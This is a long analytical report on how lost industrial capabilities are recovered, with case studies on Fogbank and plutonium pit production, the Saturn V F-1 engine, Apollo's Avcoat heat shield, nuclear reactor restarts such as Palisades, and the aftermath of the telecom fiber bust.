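In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains American warheads, began a program to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on the Navy's submarine-launched missiles. The work required more of a material called Fogbank, which the government had made in the 1980s. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost everyone who knew how had retired or left. The production facilities had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained.

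In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with its final batches. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", but the first refurbished warhead still came a year late, in September 2008. The Navy had to replace aging parts in its old warheads while it waited. GAO put the added cost at $69 million, about 2 percent of what NNSA then expected the whole program to cost. Of that, $22 million went toward fixing Fogbank production, $23 million paid for developing a substitute material, and $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant in Texas on standby, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills.

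NNSA knew in 2000 that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, though people often tell the story as if the agency found out too late. It ranked the material among the program's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, to experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute that would be easier to make.

NNSA did not follow through on any of the three plans. The new plant opened about a year late because of an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over which safety rules applied. The manager of the warhead program had no authority over the plant's construction and couldn't settle the dispute. Work at the pilot plant lapsed after 2003 because NNSA had moved the money to other warheads, and it later resumed on a smaller scale than planned. NNSA dropped the substitute material at the outset, partly because the Navy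 preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests and partly because NNSA was confident it could make Fogbank again. A review of its previous refurbishment, of the W87 warhead, had already warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often a false assumption.

GAO concluded that the delay in opening the plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the program, and the dates support this. NNSA had allowed 30 months between the plant's opening and the first refurbished warhead, and the actual interval was also about 30 months. NNSA had therefore estimated the time needed for relearning fairly well, although relearning might have taken longer without the crash effort.

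Lost skill may still have contributed to the late opening, because the site in Tennessee had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate instruments. So the program suffered from a lack of recent practice in both making the material and building plants, and the second may have delayed it more.

William Ostendorff, NNSA's principal deputy administrator, replied in December 2008 that the agency generally agreed with the audit. He acknowledged that NNSA had prepared a risk plan for one weapon but that "funding prioritization had an adverse effect" on carrying it out. He wrote that NNSA would now require senior managers to accept, reduce or wait out known risks at fixed checkpoints, but conceded that competition for funds remained an issue. GAO later closed two of its recommendations as not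 implemented. They were to set realistic schedules for refurbishing warheads and to have the managers of new plants coordinate with the warhead programs that depend on those plants.

The same audit describes a plastic in the B61 bomb that NNSA tried and failed to replace. The agency no longer made the plastic and planned to reuse its old supply. When tests showed that the plastic did not work properly under certain conditions, NNSA spent $11 million trying to develop a better one. It then learned that the military's requirement for the bomb to work in those conditions dated from the 1960s and no longer applied. NNSA went back to the old plastic, taking what it needed from bombs it was dismantling.

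### Plutonium pits

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear warhead. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made most American pits from 1952 until 1989, and during the Cold War the country could produce more than 1,000 a year. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the Department of Energy lost the ability to make pits when the plant closed, and in 1996 it directed Los Alamos National Laboratory to restore that ability, starting with pits for the W88 warhead.

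Los Alamos already had experience making pits, having made the first ones in 1945 and continued to make small numbers for research. It also had some experienced staff. According to the laboratory, a manager named Olivas, who had run the plutonium metalworking shop at Rocky Flats, moved to Los Alamos in 1989. He led prototype pit production there until nuclear testing stopped, retired in 2006, and then returned as a contractor to teach the next generation.

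Even with these advantages, NNSA says the effort took about ten years. Los Alamos produced its first certified pit in 2007. The laboratory says it had to develop new production techniques, qualify new materials and prove without nuclear tests that the pits would work. Even a team that remembered everything about Rocky Flats would have faced the last task, because the United States had stopped testing in 1992.

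By 2011 Los Alamos had replaced the pits in 31 W88 warheads. It could make up to 10 pits a year, and it stopped in 2012 because it had enough, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023). The laboratory later restarted production a second time, and in late 2024 it completed the first certified pit for a newer warhead, the W87-1.

Volume production is much further away. The law requires a capacity of 80 pits a year by 2030. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise*, published in February 2026, describes a plan for Los Alamos to reach 30 a year by December 2028 and for a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina to make at least 50 a year from 2036. If both dates hold, the country will reach the required rate 47 years after Rocky Flats closed, and that rate is less than a tenth of its Cold War capacity.

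The Savannah River plant accounts for most of the cost. In 2021 NNSA expected the whole project to cost between $6.9 billion and $11.1 billion. In October 2026 it set a baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building alone (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*, 2026). That is about the upper end of GAO's 2023 cost range for pit production at both sites. GAO noted in April 2026 that NNSA still had no complete estimate of the cost of restoring production but expected to have one in December.

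Little of this money seems to be going toward rediscovering how to make a pit. The plant will use 33 critical technologies, mostly for processing, machining and assembling plutonium. By August 2022, an outside review had found that all of them had reached at least the stage of a working prototype in realistic conditions. The estimate still roughly doubled. NNSA attributes the increase partly to changes in the plant's scope, such as extra space for future work and backups for equipment whose failure would stop production. It also cites a contractor that missed its targets and a shortage of qualified design engineers. Bids for gloveboxes, the sealed compartments in which people handle plutonium, came in about 40 percent above plan.

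The Department of Energy found that the contractor did little of the construction it had planned for fiscal 2025. In May 2026, NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, told senators that the timeline and budget were unacceptable and that the agency was rebidding the site's contract (Salem 2026, *NNSA’s Williams expresses disappointment in SRPPF*).

The long pause may have caused the shortage of design engineers, since few people have designed a plutonium plant in recent decades. The closest figure for the cost of rebuilding skill is the cost of a training center where future workers will practice, without nuclear material, on equipment much like the plant's. NNSA first expected the center to cost $370 million. The estimate rose above $2 billion after the agency decided that the equipment should be nearly identical to the plant's, then fell when the agency relaxed some of those requirements in August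 2025. Even at $2 billion, the center would cost less than a tenth as much as the main building. GAO gives no separate figure for the cost of modern safety rules.

NNSA never stopped processing uranium, as an old building in Tennessee is still in use while the agency builds its replacement. But the replacement, the Uranium Processing Facility, is six years late, and its two main buildings are $3.8 billion, or 64 percent, over their original budgets. GAO attributes about 80 percent of the cost overruns on NNSA's major projects under construction to these two buildings. Most of the trouble at Savannah River could therefore have occurred even if Rocky Flats had never closed. Both projects may still have suffered from a lack of practice in building such plants, as the Fogbank plant did.

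### The Saturn V's main engine

The plans for the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, survived, contrary to a persistent story that NASA lost or destroyed them. So did a number of complete F-1 engines. Five F-1s powered the rocket's first stage, and the last F-1 flew in 1973. About forty years later, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center took a stored engine apart to see whether an updated version could power a new rocket. Most of these engineers were too young to have worked on the original.

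They found that the drawings did not fully describe the engines. Workers had built each one largely by hand, with a lot of intricate welding, and had made adjustments that never reached the official plans. Many of those workers had since died. The team scanned the parts to make a three-dimensional computer model of what the builders had actually made. In January 2013 the team test-fired an original gas generator, the small burner that drives the engine's fuel and oxygen pumps.

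The test showed that young engineers could understand and run part of the old engine, but not that anyone could build a new one. The proposed successor, the F-1B, would have replaced much of the hand welding with simpler parts and modern manufacturing, so its builders would not have needed all the old skills. NASA never put it into production, so nobody knows what a full recovery would have cost.

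Some of the most expensive knowledge survived. In the 1960s, engineers fired full-size engines and engine parts about 2,000 times to cure violent instability in the burning fuel, mostly by trial and error. Their solution is visible in the shape of the injector, the plate that sprays propellant into the chamber. Anyone who copies the injector benefits from those tests, but a designer who changes it may have to repeat some of them.

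### Apollo's heat shield

NASA did put another Apollo product back into use, a material called Avcoat that protected the capsule by slowly charring during re-entry. The Apollo capsule last flew in 1975, and some thirty years later NASA considered Avcoat for its new Orion capsule. The formula and flight data had survived, and a successor to the original manufacturer still existed. But that company had to change the formula to comply with newer environmental laws, and its workers had to relearn how to apply the material.

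NASA chose Avcoat for Orion's heat shield in 2009, after about three years of work on candidate materials. John Kowal, who managed Orion's heat protection, said the biggest challenge had been reviving the manufacturing so that the new material performed like Apollo's. The cost of that revival is hard to separate from the cost of Orion's other heat-shield work.

As on Apollo, technicians injected the material, Avcoat, by hand into more than 300,000 cells of a honeycomb. A shield made this way protected Orion on its first test flight in 2014. NASA then switched to large, ready-made blocks, which were quicker to produce. On the Artemis I flight around the Moon in 2022, the block shield lost chunks of charred material in more than 100 places, although the capsule landed safely. Investigators found that gas had built up inside the Avcoat because the material was not permeable enough for it to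 escape. Where the Avcoat was more permeable, it did not crack.

That failure is poor evidence of forgetting, since the shield built by the old method had worked and Artemis I also followed a different path through the atmosphere. But it does illustrate a risk of reviving an old process. Later engineers could learn from Apollo's records that a certain combination of material, honeycomb and flight path was safe, but the records did not contain everything they needed to know once they changed that combination.

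### Plutonium for spacecraft

Plutonium-238, a different isotope from the one used in weapons, gives off steady heat that some spacecraft convert into electricity where sunlight is too weak or unreliable. The United States stopped making plutonium-238 in 1988 and later bought it from Russia, until Russia stopped selling it.

In December 2015 Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced that it had made 50 grams of plutonium-238, the first American production in nearly thirty years. The project had formally begun about two years earlier, and NASA was paying around $15 million a year for it. It could start quickly because the government had kept a stock of the raw material, and Oak Ridge already had a working research reactor and chemists who routinely handled radioactive materials, though it had no production line.

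The first batch of 50 grams was far too small to be a useful supply. The Mars rover Perseverance alone carries 4.8 kilograms of plutonium dioxide. The Department of Energy aimed to produce 1.5 kilograms a year by 2026, thirty times the first batch, which meant making and processing far more material than a laboratory normally would.

### What the recoveries have in common

The table compares the five cases. The recovery times start at different points and end with different results, so they are only roughly comparable.

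| Process | Gap | What survived | What was missing | Time to first result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | About 20 years | Pilot plant, a few records | Main plant, most records, nearly all experienced staff | 8 years from the start of the program |
| W88 pits | 18 years | Research plant, finished pits, some veterans | Production plant, nuclear tests | 11 years |
| F-1 engine | About 40 years | Drawings, complete engines | Shop-floor methods, most of the builders | Test of an original part only |
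| Avcoat | About 30 years | Formula, flight data, successor company | A formula that met current rules, practice in applying it | About 3 years |
| Plutonium-238 | 27 years | Raw material, reactor, working chemists | Production line | About 2 years |

The length of the gap predicts very little in these cases. Fogbank had one of the shortest gaps but took eight years to recover, while plutonium-238 took two years after a longer gap. Continuing related work seems to have helped more than having a short gap. Oak Ridge's chemists had stayed in practice on other materials. Los Alamos had also stayed in practice, but it still needed 11 years, in part because it had to certify a weapon without testing it.

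Surviving examples also helped, because engineers could take them apart or compare new versions with them. But an example often doesn't show how its makers produced it or which details they could safely have changed. Drawings leave out tacit knowledge and any property that nobody measured because it had never caused trouble.

Fogbank is weaker evidence of the limits of good records than its reputation suggests. NNSA had kept few records, so the case cannot show how useful a full set would have been. The F-1 is a better example, though engineers never had to build a complete engine from its records.

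As with submarines, the customer in each case was a government that could keep paying when work failed or ran late. The cases are therefore better evidence of whether a lost process can be recovered than of whether ordinary customers would accept the price.

### The cases nobody writes up

Fogbank is well known because the attempt to make it again went wrong. Congress asked GAO to examine the W76 and B61 after NNSA had run into serious trouble with the W87, and the auditors concentrated on two of the most significant technical problems. A refurbished warhead contains many other parts, and NNSA's plants had presumably not made some of those for years either. Nobody would have commissioned an audit of a part that a team managed to make from the old instructions after two failed batches.

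Famous cases probably make lost processes look harder to recover than they usually are. The size of this bias is hard to estimate, because GAO has also reported continuing problems with NNSA's facilities for uranium, lithium, explosives and microelectronics. A fairer study would take every part of a discontinued product and record how long each took to make again.

Some hard cases are also missing from the accounts. When a process looks too expensive to revive, engineers usually redesign the product, salvage old parts or persuade the customer to drop the requirement, as happened with the B61's plastic. The loss is then recorded as a design change, or not at all.

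## Restarts of idle reactors and half-built plants

Engineers restarting a closed reactor have far more to work with than those who had to remake Fogbank. The reactor is still on its site, usually with its maintenance records, and some of the people who ran it may be willing to return. Restarts therefore give some idea of what is lost in a pause when the equipment survives but part of the organization has dispersed. They mostly test the condition of equipment and the skill of operators, while finishing a half-built plant also tests the skill of builders.

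### Three closed reactors in the United States

No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it, according to the Associated Press's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). Three American companies are now trying to do this. Their plants all closed before their licenses expired, largely because the electricity was too expensive. Demand from data centers has since made that electricity attractive again, and Microsoft and Google have agreed to buy power from two of the plants.

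| Plant | Last ran | Capacity (megawatts) | Federal loan, up to | Loan per kilowatt | Expected restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | May 2022 | 805 | $1.52 billion | $1,900 | Around the end of 2026 |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | September 2019 | 835 | $1 billion | $1,200 | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | August 2020 | 615 | $1.9 billion | $3,100 | Spring 2029 |

The loans understate the full cost, because the owners also spend their own money. Industrial Info Resources' *Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity* puts the cost of restarting Crane at about $1.6 billion, or $1,900 per kilowatt. That is less than a quarter of the $8,300 per kilowatt that Shirvan expects for the next AP1000s, although a new reactor should run for decades longer than a restarted one.

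Crane is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1, which stands beside the reactor that had the 1979 accident. Its owner, Constellation, first aimed to restart it in 2028 and later moved the date to 2027. The NRC finished its environmental review in September 2026. Constellation also needed a way to deliver the power, which can be a serious obstacle for a closed plant even if nothing inside it has decayed. In June, federal energy regulators let it transfer 760 megawatts of grid-connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

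NextEra had planned to close its Duane Arnold nuclear plant in October 2020, but a storm damaged a cooling tower that August and the company decided repairs weren't worth the money. In 2025, it announced a plan to restart the plant (Plumer 2026, *U.S. to Lend $1.9 Billion to Restart a Shuttered Nuclear Plant*). Some of the restart work will therefore repair storm damage rather than the effects of standing idle.

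Constellation and NextEra both run other reactors, so they already have managers and instructors, although operators need a license for the particular plant they will run. Palisades belongs to Holtec, which had never operated a power reactor.

### Palisades, step by step

Holtec bought Palisades in June 2022 to dismantle it. The previous owner, Entergy, had already removed the fuel and certified that the plant would never run again. Holtec told the NRC in March 2023 that it wanted to restart the plant, and it applied that September for an exemption from the rule that made the closure permanent. It then had to transfer the license to a new operating company and restore the plant's operating rules, emergency plan and quality program. The NRC had never handled such a request but decided that its existing procedures were enough. It had approved the main changes by late July 2025, 22 months after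 the first application.

The steam generators were the biggest physical problem. Each of the two contains thousands of thin tubes that carry hot radioactive water from the reactor. The tubes boil the clean water around them to make steam for the turbine, and a cracked tube can leak radioactive water into the steam system. NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Reauthorization of Power Operations* (2025) counted 1,032 degraded tubes out of 16,438, or about 6 percent. Earlier owners had plugged 1,159 over roughly three decades, apparently including about 600 as a precaution when the generators were new.

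Part of the damage probably came from how the plant was shut down. Operators normally protect idle steam generators with "wet layup", filling them with water whose chemistry prevents corrosion. Holtec's spokesman said that nobody had followed the standard layup procedure when Palisades closed, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Holtec put the generators into wet layup only after it decided to attempt a restart, according to an NRC finding quoted in *New NRC Report Highlights Dangerous Components at Palisades Nuclear Plant*, a statement from the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear.

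The tubes were also about thirty years old and made of an alloy now known to crack easily, as the Washington Examiner reports in *Investigation of Michigan nuclear power plant reveals extensive safety issues*. Nobody has published an estimate of how many would have cracked if Entergy had preserved them properly. The advisory committee said only that deferred maintenance and uncontrolled water chemistry may have increased the cracking.

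Holtec chose to repair the tubes instead of replacing the generators. Crews strengthened damaged sections by fitting metal sleeves inside them, which let water flow through. They also reopened about half of the 600 tubes plugged at the start and kept the sound ones in use. The sleeves were in place by September 2025, and the NRC approved their use on October 30.

The staff appears to have been easier to restore. Many former employees came back, and Holtec restarted the training program early. By September 2025 the industry's training academy had fully accredited the program in operations, maintenance, chemistry, radiation protection and engineering. Training continued until shortly before fuel loading, and the NRC cleared the plant to give an operator licensing exam in the first week of August 2026.

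The organization still showed signs of strain. In 2026 the NRC exempted some staff from limits on working hours until nine days before fuel loading. Inspectors found that when sensors detected airborne radiation on two days in February, workers did not take all the required precautions or alert the radiation protection manager, according to Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026). *Damaged nuclear fuel assembly retrieved but criticism of Palisades restart plan escalates* (Combs, 2026) reports that the NRC later warned Holtec about a "chilled work environment", the agency's term for a workplace where people hesitate to raise safety concerns. Plants that never closed also break rules, so these lapses are only suggestive evidence that the shutdown weakened the organization.

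At the end of August 2026, crews at Palisades began loading a mix of new fuel and partly used fuel from the plant's last years of operation. They had to stop in September because one fuel assembly tilted after the loading machine released it. Engineers designed and built a tool to retrieve it in two weeks. By November 30 all 204 assemblies were in place and workers had bolted down the reactor's lid, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). They still had to test the safety systems, heat and pressurize the plant, start the nuclear reaction and connect the generator to the grid.

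### Why Palisades was late

In July 2024 an NRC official said the plant could restart as early as August 2025. Holtec later aimed for the end of 2025, then early 2026, then February or March. By July 2026 it was giving no firm date, although its chief executive expected a restart before a power supply contract takes effect in March 2027, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Palisades* (2026). In late October the US energy secretary predicted a restart before the end of the year, which would still be more than a year after the August 2025 date.

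Licensing explains little of the final year of delay, because the NRC had approved the main license changes by July 2025 and the sleeves by October. Funding doesn't explain it either, since the government completed the loan agreement in 2024. A lawsuit by environmental groups failed to stop the work.

The remaining work was physical. Dwyer (2025) reported in *Palisades nuclear plant restart plans pushed back to "early 2026"* that the turbine was still in pieces for inspection and repair in December 2025. Crews also chemically cleaned the reactor's cooling system, replaced fittings on the lid of the reactor vessel and installed a new fuel-handling machine. More than 5,000 smaller tasks remained in July 2026.

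Some of this work would have been necessary even without a shutdown, because Holtec wants to run Palisades until 2051, two decades beyond its present license, and an old plant needs worn equipment replaced to run that long. Entergy may also have postponed maintenance while it prepared to close the plant. The original schedule was also optimistic. Holtec's president, Kelly Trice, had described the plant as "in really good shape" and the project as early and under budget, according to Breakthrough Energy's *New horizons for nuclear power on the banks of Lake Michigan*. The delay is therefore evidence of decay, but the idle years caused only part of the delay.

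### Are restarted reactors safe?

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told the Associated Press that restarts are risky and that the public money should go toward reducing safety risks. He argued that most American plants were built between 1970 and 1990 to withstand the natural disasters of that era, and that climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and severe. He accepts that owners could restore these plants if regulators set the right level of safety and the owners spent enough to meet it, but he thinks this isn't happening.

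Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, compared restarting a reactor to getting a car running after it has sat for a few years. The reactor's owner has to bring back trained workers, check every system, obtain fuel and restore the license. Allen considers this a lot to keep track of but relatively straightforward.

Allen's reply doesn't fully answer Lyman, because a plant can be restored to its old condition and still be designed for milder storms. But Lyman's objection applies equally to reactors of the same age that never closed. If the objection is correct, it is a reason to upgrade the whole fleet, and it provides little evidence about the effects of a pause.

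The steam generators are a concern specific to Palisades. Five groups opposed to the restart argued that Holtec should replace them. Their expert, Arnold Gundersen, said that corrosive chemicals had collected in crevices during two years without proper layup and that sleeves would not stop the corrosion there. In its *Memorandum and Order* (2026), the NRC rejected the groups' request for a hearing. It ruled that the only issue was whether sleeves were a safe repair, regardless of who had damaged the tubes or when. Holtec would still have to plug tubes with defects deep in the plate where Gundersen expected corrosion.

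This ruling did not establish that the idle years had been harmless. The advisory committee was more cautious. Although it found the restart process sound and noted that a Pennsylvania reactor had run with similar sleeves for over ten years, it was unsure how fast the cracks would grow and wanted Holtec to consider this when scheduling the next inspection. It also advised inspectors to be especially watchful during the first operating cycle.

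### Browns Ferry and Watts Bar

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, restarted a reactor after a much longer gap of 22 years. It shut all three units at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1985 over safety and management problems. Two returned in the 1990s, but Unit 1 stayed idle until TVA decided in 2002 to restore it. The work took five years, as planned, and cost about $1.8 billion, or $1,600 per kilowatt in the prices of the time. Unit 1 restarted in May 2007.

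Crews replaced a lot of pipe, cable and equipment, partly to match changes TVA had already made to the site's other two reactors. TVA had kept Unit 1's operating license, and it had people running the other two reactors, which were nearly identical. Browns Ferry kept closer to its schedule after 22 idle years than Palisades did after four. As with the lost weapons processes, keeping related work going may have mattered more than the length of the gap.

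Finishing a half-built plant was harder. TVA stopped building Watts Bar Unit 2 in Tennessee in 1985 and resumed in 2007. It expected to finish in 2012 for about $2.5 billion, but the unit entered commercial operation in October 2016 and cost about $4.7 billion to complete, or $4,100 per kilowatt. During the halt TVA had removed parts for use in other reactors, so not all of the losses came from decay. TVA blamed much of the overrun on a poor estimate and inadequate planning. Safety requirements had also changed after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan.

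Watts Bar 2 had trouble with its steam generators as well. The NRC approved sleeves for their tubes in 2020, but TVA never installed any. It replaced the generators less than two years later, after only about six years of operation. The tubes were made of an older alloy that is prone to cracking, so the early replacement doesn't prove that storage damaged the generators.

### Japan and V.C. Summer

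Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident, and by early 2026 it had restarted 15 of the 33 that remained usable. Physical decay was rarely the main obstacle. Sendai 1, the first reactor to return under new safety rules, restarted in August 2015 after about four years idle. Seawater leaked into its condenser, which turns used steam back into water, but the reactor was in commercial operation within a month of restarting.

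Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 took far longer to restart. It shut down in March 2012 and stayed idle for nearly fourteen years, more than eight of them after the regulator approved its safety upgrades in December 2017. The regulator barred the plant from operating between 2021 and 2023 because of security failures, and the local governor did not consent to a restart until November 2025. The owner started the reactor in January 2026, stopped it within a day because of a control-rod alarm, and started it again in February.

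Japanese utilities spent heavily on these plants, but much of the money paid for sea walls, backup power and other new protection, so the spending is a poor measure of decay. The companies also expected to restart their reactors, which gave them a reason to maintain the equipment and keep training operators. But after a decade, many operators had never operated a running reactor.

Completing V.C. Summer would test whether builders can finish a plant that has stood half-built since 2017. In December 2025 Santee Cooper, the state-owned utility that holds the site, agreed to work with Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, on completing the two AP1000 reactors. Brookfield planned to study the project for up to two years before deciding whether to build, so there is no reliable cost per kilowatt yet. Santee Cooper has kept much of the equipment in storage, and builders can now use the finished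 design from Vogtle. But the project's original licenses ended in 2019, and most of its workforce left long ago.

### Which reactors get a second chance

These cases make restarts look easier than they would be for an average closed plant. Palisades was one of about a dozen American reactors to close in recent years, according to Newsio's *Michigan nuclear plant shows the challenges the U.S. will face* (2025). Experts told Plumer that Duane Arnold was the only other closed reactor, besides Palisades and Crane, that could still plausibly reopen. Owners of the rest, such as Indian Point in New York, have dismantled too much to restart them. The figure of $1,900 per kilowatt is therefore for a restart at one of the few closed plants that had not been dismantled.

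When choosing plants to restart, owners give more weight to whether a plant is intact than to how well it was preserved. The tubes at Palisades were carelessly preserved during the shutdown, but Holtec had done nothing irreversible since starting decommissioning, and that mattered more to the plant's survival. A similar mistake could prevent a restart elsewhere if repairs cost more than buyers would pay.

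Good mothballing has to begin as soon as a plant shuts down. Workers keep the steam generators filled with treated water, keep other systems drained and dry, and turn large shafts from time to time so they don't bend under their own weight. The owner also has to keep the records, the license and the grid connection. An owner who expects to restart, as Japan's utilities did, has good reason to pay for this work. Entergy, however, closed Palisades expecting it to be demolished, and Holtec did not tell regulators that it wanted a restart until ten months later.

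## What investment busts left behind, from fiber networks to data centers

Restarting a closed reactor costs far less than building a new one, mostly because an earlier owner already paid for the plant. An investment bust can lower costs for a whole industry in the same way. Investors build too much and lose their money, and later users buy the assets for a fraction of what they cost to build. If those assets last, a collapse could make the next advance cheaper rather than lead to a self-reinforcing stall. The best-known example is the optical fiber that telecom companies laid in the late 1990s.

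### The fiber glut

By early 2002, dozens of companies had spent about $90 billion over five years to lay nearly 40 million miles of fiber in the United States, according to *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (Fordahl, 2002). That mileage is almost certainly the combined length of the individual glass strands in the cables. Many of the builders believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a claim that had spread from the telecom company WorldCom to analysts and government reports. Traffic was actually doubling closer to once a year, according to *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Dreazen).

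*What caused the telecom crash*, by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, reports that miles of long-distance fiber grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, and that better transmission equipment multiplied the capacity of each strand by about 100. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

Bandwidth prices between major American and European cities fell by about 70 percent a year for three years, according to *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002). At that rate, they would end up at about 3 percent of their starting level. A year's lease on one type of circuit between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million in 2000 and less than $150,000 in early 2002.

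Dreazen reported an estimate that 2.7 percent of the fiber installed nationwide was in use. Wired gave an estimate of about 11 percent for the cables between major American and European cities. Even in the fibers that carried traffic, companies had lit only 10 percent of the channels, according to an estimate cited in Laser Focus World.

These figures exaggerate the waste. Companies had laid spare strands so that they wouldn't have to dig up the streets again. The consulting firm TeleChoice studied 22 major American routes and found that 14 were already at or above the ideal load for an optical network, and only four were close to a glut. Many carriers failed because they had borrowed heavily and then cut prices to win customers. Odlyzko noted that total revenue from telecom services kept rising through the crash. People kept using the internet, whereas utilities had stopped ordering reactors.

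### Who bought the networks, and how long demand took to catch up

The Indian telecom company VSNL bought Tyco's global undersea network for $130 million, according to Le Maistre's *VSNL Buys Tyco's Subsea Network*. That was about 4% of the estimated $3 billion Tyco had spent on it. India's Reliance paid $211 million for the undersea operator FLAG Telecom, according to CIOL's *VSNL to buy Tyco cable unit for $130 m*. Google bought unused fiber around the United States for "pennies on the dollar", according to WNYC Studios. These purchases were not certain to pay off, because undersea networks are expensive to maintain and bandwidth was still very cheap.

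Odlyzko's figures allow a rough estimate of how long the glut should have lasted. If capacity matched demand in 1997, it was about 125 times demand by the end of 2001. Demand would have taken 14 years to catch up if it kept growing fourfold every four years, or seven years if it doubled annually, as internet traffic alone was doing.

Even 14 years was not long enough for demand to fill the cables under the Atlantic. Companies laid ten cables worth $10 billion between 1998 and 2003 and then none for 12 years, according to International Business Times' *Hibernia Networks Bets Speed Of New Fiber Optic Cable Will Win Customers*. In 2015, customers were using only about 20 percent of the potential capacity between New York and London, partly because new equipment kept raising that potential. Most of the cables from the boom were designed to last 25 years, and half of that time had already passed.

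Fiber construction on land recovered sooner. Companies installed 19 million miles of fiber in the United States in 2011, the most since 2000, according to *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* in *Communications of the ACM*. Much of the old fiber was still unused, but the new lines often went to buildings and towns that the first boom had missed.

It is less certain than people often assume that the leftover fiber sped up the next advance. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* argues that it did, because surviving carriers could light old strands for much less than the cost of digging new trenches, and the cheap bandwidth helped make cloud computing a workable business. But Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, wrote that much of the fiber from around 2000 was probably never lit, because better fiber came on the market. This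 was his impression from talking to people in the industry, and he asked for real data. He added that carriers had often buried four conduits and pulled fiber through only one. Some later ran newer fiber through the empty conduits, and in those places the trench was worth more than the original fiber.

Britain's railway mania of the 1840s also left useful railways behind, although railway share prices fell by nearly two-thirds between 1845 and 1849. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that trustworthy figures available at the time showed there would be too little demand. The network was also inefficient. Odlyzko (2016) cites work by the historian Mark Casson, who designed an alternative to the 1914 system with about 13,000 miles of route instead of 20,000. The mania accounts for only part of the excess, because companies kept building for decades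 afterward.

### The companies that made the equipment

The same bust that left cheap fiber behind also ruined many of the companies that made fiber and the equipment to light it. Corning, the largest fiber maker, idled its plants and laid off 12,000 workers. Lucent, the world's largest maker of telecom equipment in 1999, had lost about 80 percent of its staff by 2006 (Lazonick and March, *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*). Its Canadian rival Nortel cut research spending by 72 percent between 2000 and 2008 (figures in Henderson, *Nortel doomed by tech blind spots, buying binge and failure to listen*, 2015).

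| Measure | Near the peak | After the bust |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent employees | 153,000 (1999) | 29,800 (2006) |
| Lucent revenue | $38.3 billion (1999) | $8.8 billion (2006) |
| Nortel research spending | $5.9 billion (2000) | $1.7 billion (2008) |
| Conference attendance | 37,806 (2001) | 15,023 (2003) |

Lucent's figures overstate the loss of skill because the company also spun off whole divisions. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001) reported that Lucent's research arm, Bell Labs, lost people both to the company's financial troubles and to the spin-off of its microelectronics business. Conference attendance in 2003 was also still well above the 10,206 of 1999, so the field had lost only part of its growth during the bubble.

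The American telecom equipment industry did not recover, however. According to *Who Lost Lucent?* in American Affairs, the United States made a third of the world's telecom equipment in 1997 but later had no major producer of its own. The essay partly blames Lucent and Nortel for cutting research to meet share-price targets and for failing to keep their core businesses intact through the downturn. Ericsson, a Swedish rival controlled by banks, planned for the longer term and thrived in the following decade. Companies on both sides of the Atlantic went through the same slump, so the comparison suggests that what a company preserves during a bust can affect whether it recovers.

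But the essay also blames American antitrust policy, Chinese protection of Huawei, and loans that Lucent and Nortel made to customers who went bankrupt. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also stresses China's support for Huawei. Lucent might have lost its market to a subsidized rival even if it had kept all its engineers.

Nortel's history is evidence against rapid forgetting. Researchers at the University of Ottawa found that its scientists were still among the world leaders in wireless and optical technology when it went bankrupt in 2009, despite years of cuts. They blamed the failure on managers, who had spent $32 billion on acquisitions and neglected products from Nortel's own laboratories. According to Ottawa Business Journal's *‘Nortel did not need to die’*, many former employees took their skills to other companies or started their own, but ten years later employment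 in Ottawa's technology sector was still below its earlier level.

An unlit cable can sit idle without anyone keeping up their skills, but an equipment maker needs engineers, customers and money to develop its next product. After Lucent and Nortel declined, North American carriers could still expand their networks because Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei had kept making equipment.

### How long the parts of a data center last

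Some parts of a data center resemble the buried conduit, and others resemble the glass. The land does not wear out. The site's grid connection can be valuable in itself, as Constellation's transfer of connection rights to the Crane reactor showed, but an owner who stops using it may lose it. Companies expect the buildings to last for decades. Amazon writes off the cost of its buildings over up to 40 years, according to its 2024 annual report, as quoted by theCUBE Research.

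Twenty years is a reasonable assumption for the life of cooling equipment and transformers, although pumps tend to wear out sooner than transformers. Idle equipment needs care, because a cooling system left full of untreated water could corrode, much as the steam generators at Palisades probably did. Newer chips may also need more power and cooling than an old building can supply.

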